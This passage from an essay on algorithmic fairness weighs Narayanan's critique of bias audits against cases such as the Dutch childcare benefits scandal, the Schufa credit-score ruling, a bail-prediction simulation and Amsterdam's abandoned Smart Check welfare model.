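Narayanan accepts that the study of algorithmic bias has had successes, such as Amazon abandoning a résumé screener that was biased against women. But he thinks such cases are rare, and that most other cases of bias stem from broken institutions, missing protections for individuals or political disagreements that no formula can settle. His example of a political disagreement is Amazon's 2016 choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the chosen neighbourhoods. The company said it had considered only cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks the public should debate how much of a country's segregation a delivery company should have to offset.

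The argument's strength depends on how much happens between the score and the outcome. It fits Kentucky, where the same checklist led to different results for Black and white defendants because judges used it differently. But it fits the health-care algorithm poorly, because a high enough score automatically identified a patient for extra help, and replacing cost with a better target would have changed who got it. Narayanan calls the usual link between statistical properties and outcomes "nebulous", which is too strong for systems like that. He also allows that unequal error rates can be a useful warning sign, which is close to Hellman's view.

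Direct replies to the paper are hard to find. In a blog post, shirandudy discusses its challenge to audits that examine outputs without their context, and calls the paper "really interesting". The more substantial opposing case comes from research that predates the paper.

### The childcare benefits scandal and the right to appeal

The Dutch childcare benefits case is a well-known test of Narayanan's point about missing protections. The government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed the benefits. Over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and the government resigned in January 2021. The country's data protection authority found that the tax administration had discriminated by nationality.

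If the accusations had fallen evenly on every nationality, the discrimination would have gone, but 35,000 parents would still have been falsely accused. A working appeals process could have cleared many of them however the algorithm had selected them, which is why the case so far supports Narayanan.

But parents could object and go to court, so he isn't quite right to describe the case as one in which people had no opportunity for appeal. Until October 2019, however, the highest administrative court accepted a strict reading of the law under which a small mistake could mean repaying a whole year's benefit. Parents lacked an appeal in which a court could consider whether the penalty was reasonable, and adding a complaints procedure to the software would not have given them one.

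Appeals can also create a disparity of their own. Suppose an agency wrongly accuses 1,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B, and 80 percent of group A but only 50 percent of group B overturn the accusation. The number of people wrongly penalised falls from 3,000 to 1,200, but 200 of those 1,200 are from group A and 1,000 are from group B, so the ratio between the groups rises from 2 to 5. Success rates could easily differ this much if one group has less time, money or fluency in the language. Appeals are therefore another stage where discrimination can enter, and an agency should count how many people in each group appeal and how many win.

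Automation can also remove smaller chances to correct an error. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describe a home care assessment with a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none because the person was an amputee. A human reading the whole case would have noticed the absurdity, but the form had no place to record the amputation. Similarly, a borrower can tell a loan officer about a mistake in her credit file, but an online form may give her no way to report it.

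An explanation helps someone decide whether to appeal and what to correct. European data protection law gives people a right to useful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, but whether the right applies depends on what counts as such a decision. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about Schufa, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the bank's answer depends heavily on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, a rejected borrower couldn't get an explanation from anyone, because the bank doesn't know how the agency calculates the score.

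Çapkurt (2025) recounts in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* that the ruling alarmed Dutch agencies. The state's lawyers advised that using a risk profile to choose someone for an extra check probably counts as an automated decision, which no Dutch law had specifically authorised. The data protection authority was more permissive. It said agencies could use profiles without such a law if, among other things, they tested for discrimination, told people enough about the profiling and had a human make a meaningful judgement before any consequences followed. Çapkurt doubts this advice, partly because it overlooks further requirements in European human rights law.

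In a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly. This finding doesn't show how many errors appeals would correct. Still, after the childcare scandal, recipients have reason to ask how an appeal would work in practice. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* ("Algorithm policy cannot prevent a new benefits scandal", 2023) argues that people in the Netherlands still have too little protection from discriminatory risk profiles.

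### The case for using algorithms against discrimination

Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make organisations keep the records that investigators need to rerun an algorithm. They warn that discrimination could otherwise become harder to prove. With such rules, they argue, it would be easier to prove than it is now, because people lie about their reasons and often don't know them, while an algorithm has no hidden motives.

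Amsterdam's experience supports both parts of this claim. The city measured its caseworkers' errors only because it was building a model to compare with them. It then calculated results for eight demographic groups at the journalists' request, so that outsiders could examine the system without seeing anyone's file. But when staff reran parts of the analysis, they could not fully reproduce their results, or even the original division of records into training and test sets. Other agencies had examined their systems less closely. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

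Some argue, more ambitiously, that better prediction could help disadvantaged groups directly. In a simulation of bail decisions in New York City, an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could "in principle" have jailed 42 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Nine in ten of the city's jail inmates are Black or Hispanic. If the reduction were spread evenly across groups, 42 of every 100 inmates would go free, 38 of them Black or Hispanic. The jail population would still be nine-tenths Black and Hispanic, so a measure of relative disparity would show no improvement. Narayanan, who is on the other side of the debate, makes the same criticism of such measures.

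The estimate comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. "Crime" in its main results means failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. Because of selective labels, the simulation has to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Suppose 100 of 1,000 jailed people would be expected to miss court based on their records, but judges had noticed something in the courtroom that doubled the risk. Releasing them would then lead to 200 missed appearances. The researchers could partly check this assumption because cases reached strict and lenient judges more or less at random. They could start with the people a lenient judge had released, use the algorithm to pick which of them to jail, and compare the result with a stricter judge's.

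The simulation also applies the algorithm's ranking in every case. Real judges override such advice, and in Kentucky they did so often enough that the promised rise in releases mostly did not happen. The ranking also cannot reflect anything a judge values besides the predicted outcome. Narayanan points out that judges sometimes depart from a risk score because they consider young defendants less to blame. A simulation that counts only missed court dates would treat those decisions as mistakes.

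The 42 percent figure is still reasonable evidence that judges were jailing many people who posed little risk, and a better ranking could reduce that. It is weaker as a forecast of what would happen if a court adopted the software. Narayanan's main reply is that the simulation doesn't settle how much risk justifies jail. He cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people at extremely high risk of serious crime, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify them. On that view, jailing 42 percent fewer people would still leave far too many in jail.

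### The decision to automate

The decision to automate is itself a stage by the definition used for the other steps, because someone chose to build Smart Check and could have chosen otherwise. The viability assessment in Black and colleagues' 2023 list already covers part of that decision. Barocas and colleagues go further and put legitimacy before every other question of fairness. They consider it a waste of time, at best, to debate how an unjust institution distributes its decisions.

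Decision software can apply written rules, imitate people's informal judgements, or find its own rules for predicting an outcome. This distinction would have been useful to Amsterdam. Smart Check seemed to predict which applications were faulty, but its labels depended on what city staff had considered worth investigating, so it partly imitated their judgement. A city that distrusts its caseworkers' judgement should hesitate to train a model on it. Software that only applies written rules can also do serious harm. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on the evidence of a faulty computer system.

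Taking this stage seriously would answer much of Narayanan's criticism. Before building anything, an agency would have to show that the tool predicts something useful, pay for staff to hear appeals, and compare the plan with other uses of the money. Narayanan wants this kind of comparison, and cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under some conditions, a welfare programme does more good by helping more people than by spending the same money on predicting who needs help most. The child-protection trial shows that an agency can settle part of the decision by experiment.

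An auditor can test a target or a threshold by changing it and measuring the disparity again, but no such test can determine whether a city should be searching for fraud among welfare applicants at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and urged it to stop, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. The same kind of model could do this, and a person flagged by mistake would then get an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that it might be better to concentrate on preventing fraud. Choosing among these aims is a political decision, and a list of stages can only ensure that someone raises the question.

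So Narayanan seems right that nobody can certify a decision system as fair by testing its model. But if he means that such tests reveal little, he seems wrong, because without them Amsterdam would not have known about the errors its model and caseworkers made.

Deciding against automation also affects fairness. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often than others. In a note, the city also acknowledges that racism and discrimination occur within its organisation. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that the city was treating the return to the old process as if it were not a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by the time the journalists published their investigation in June 2025.
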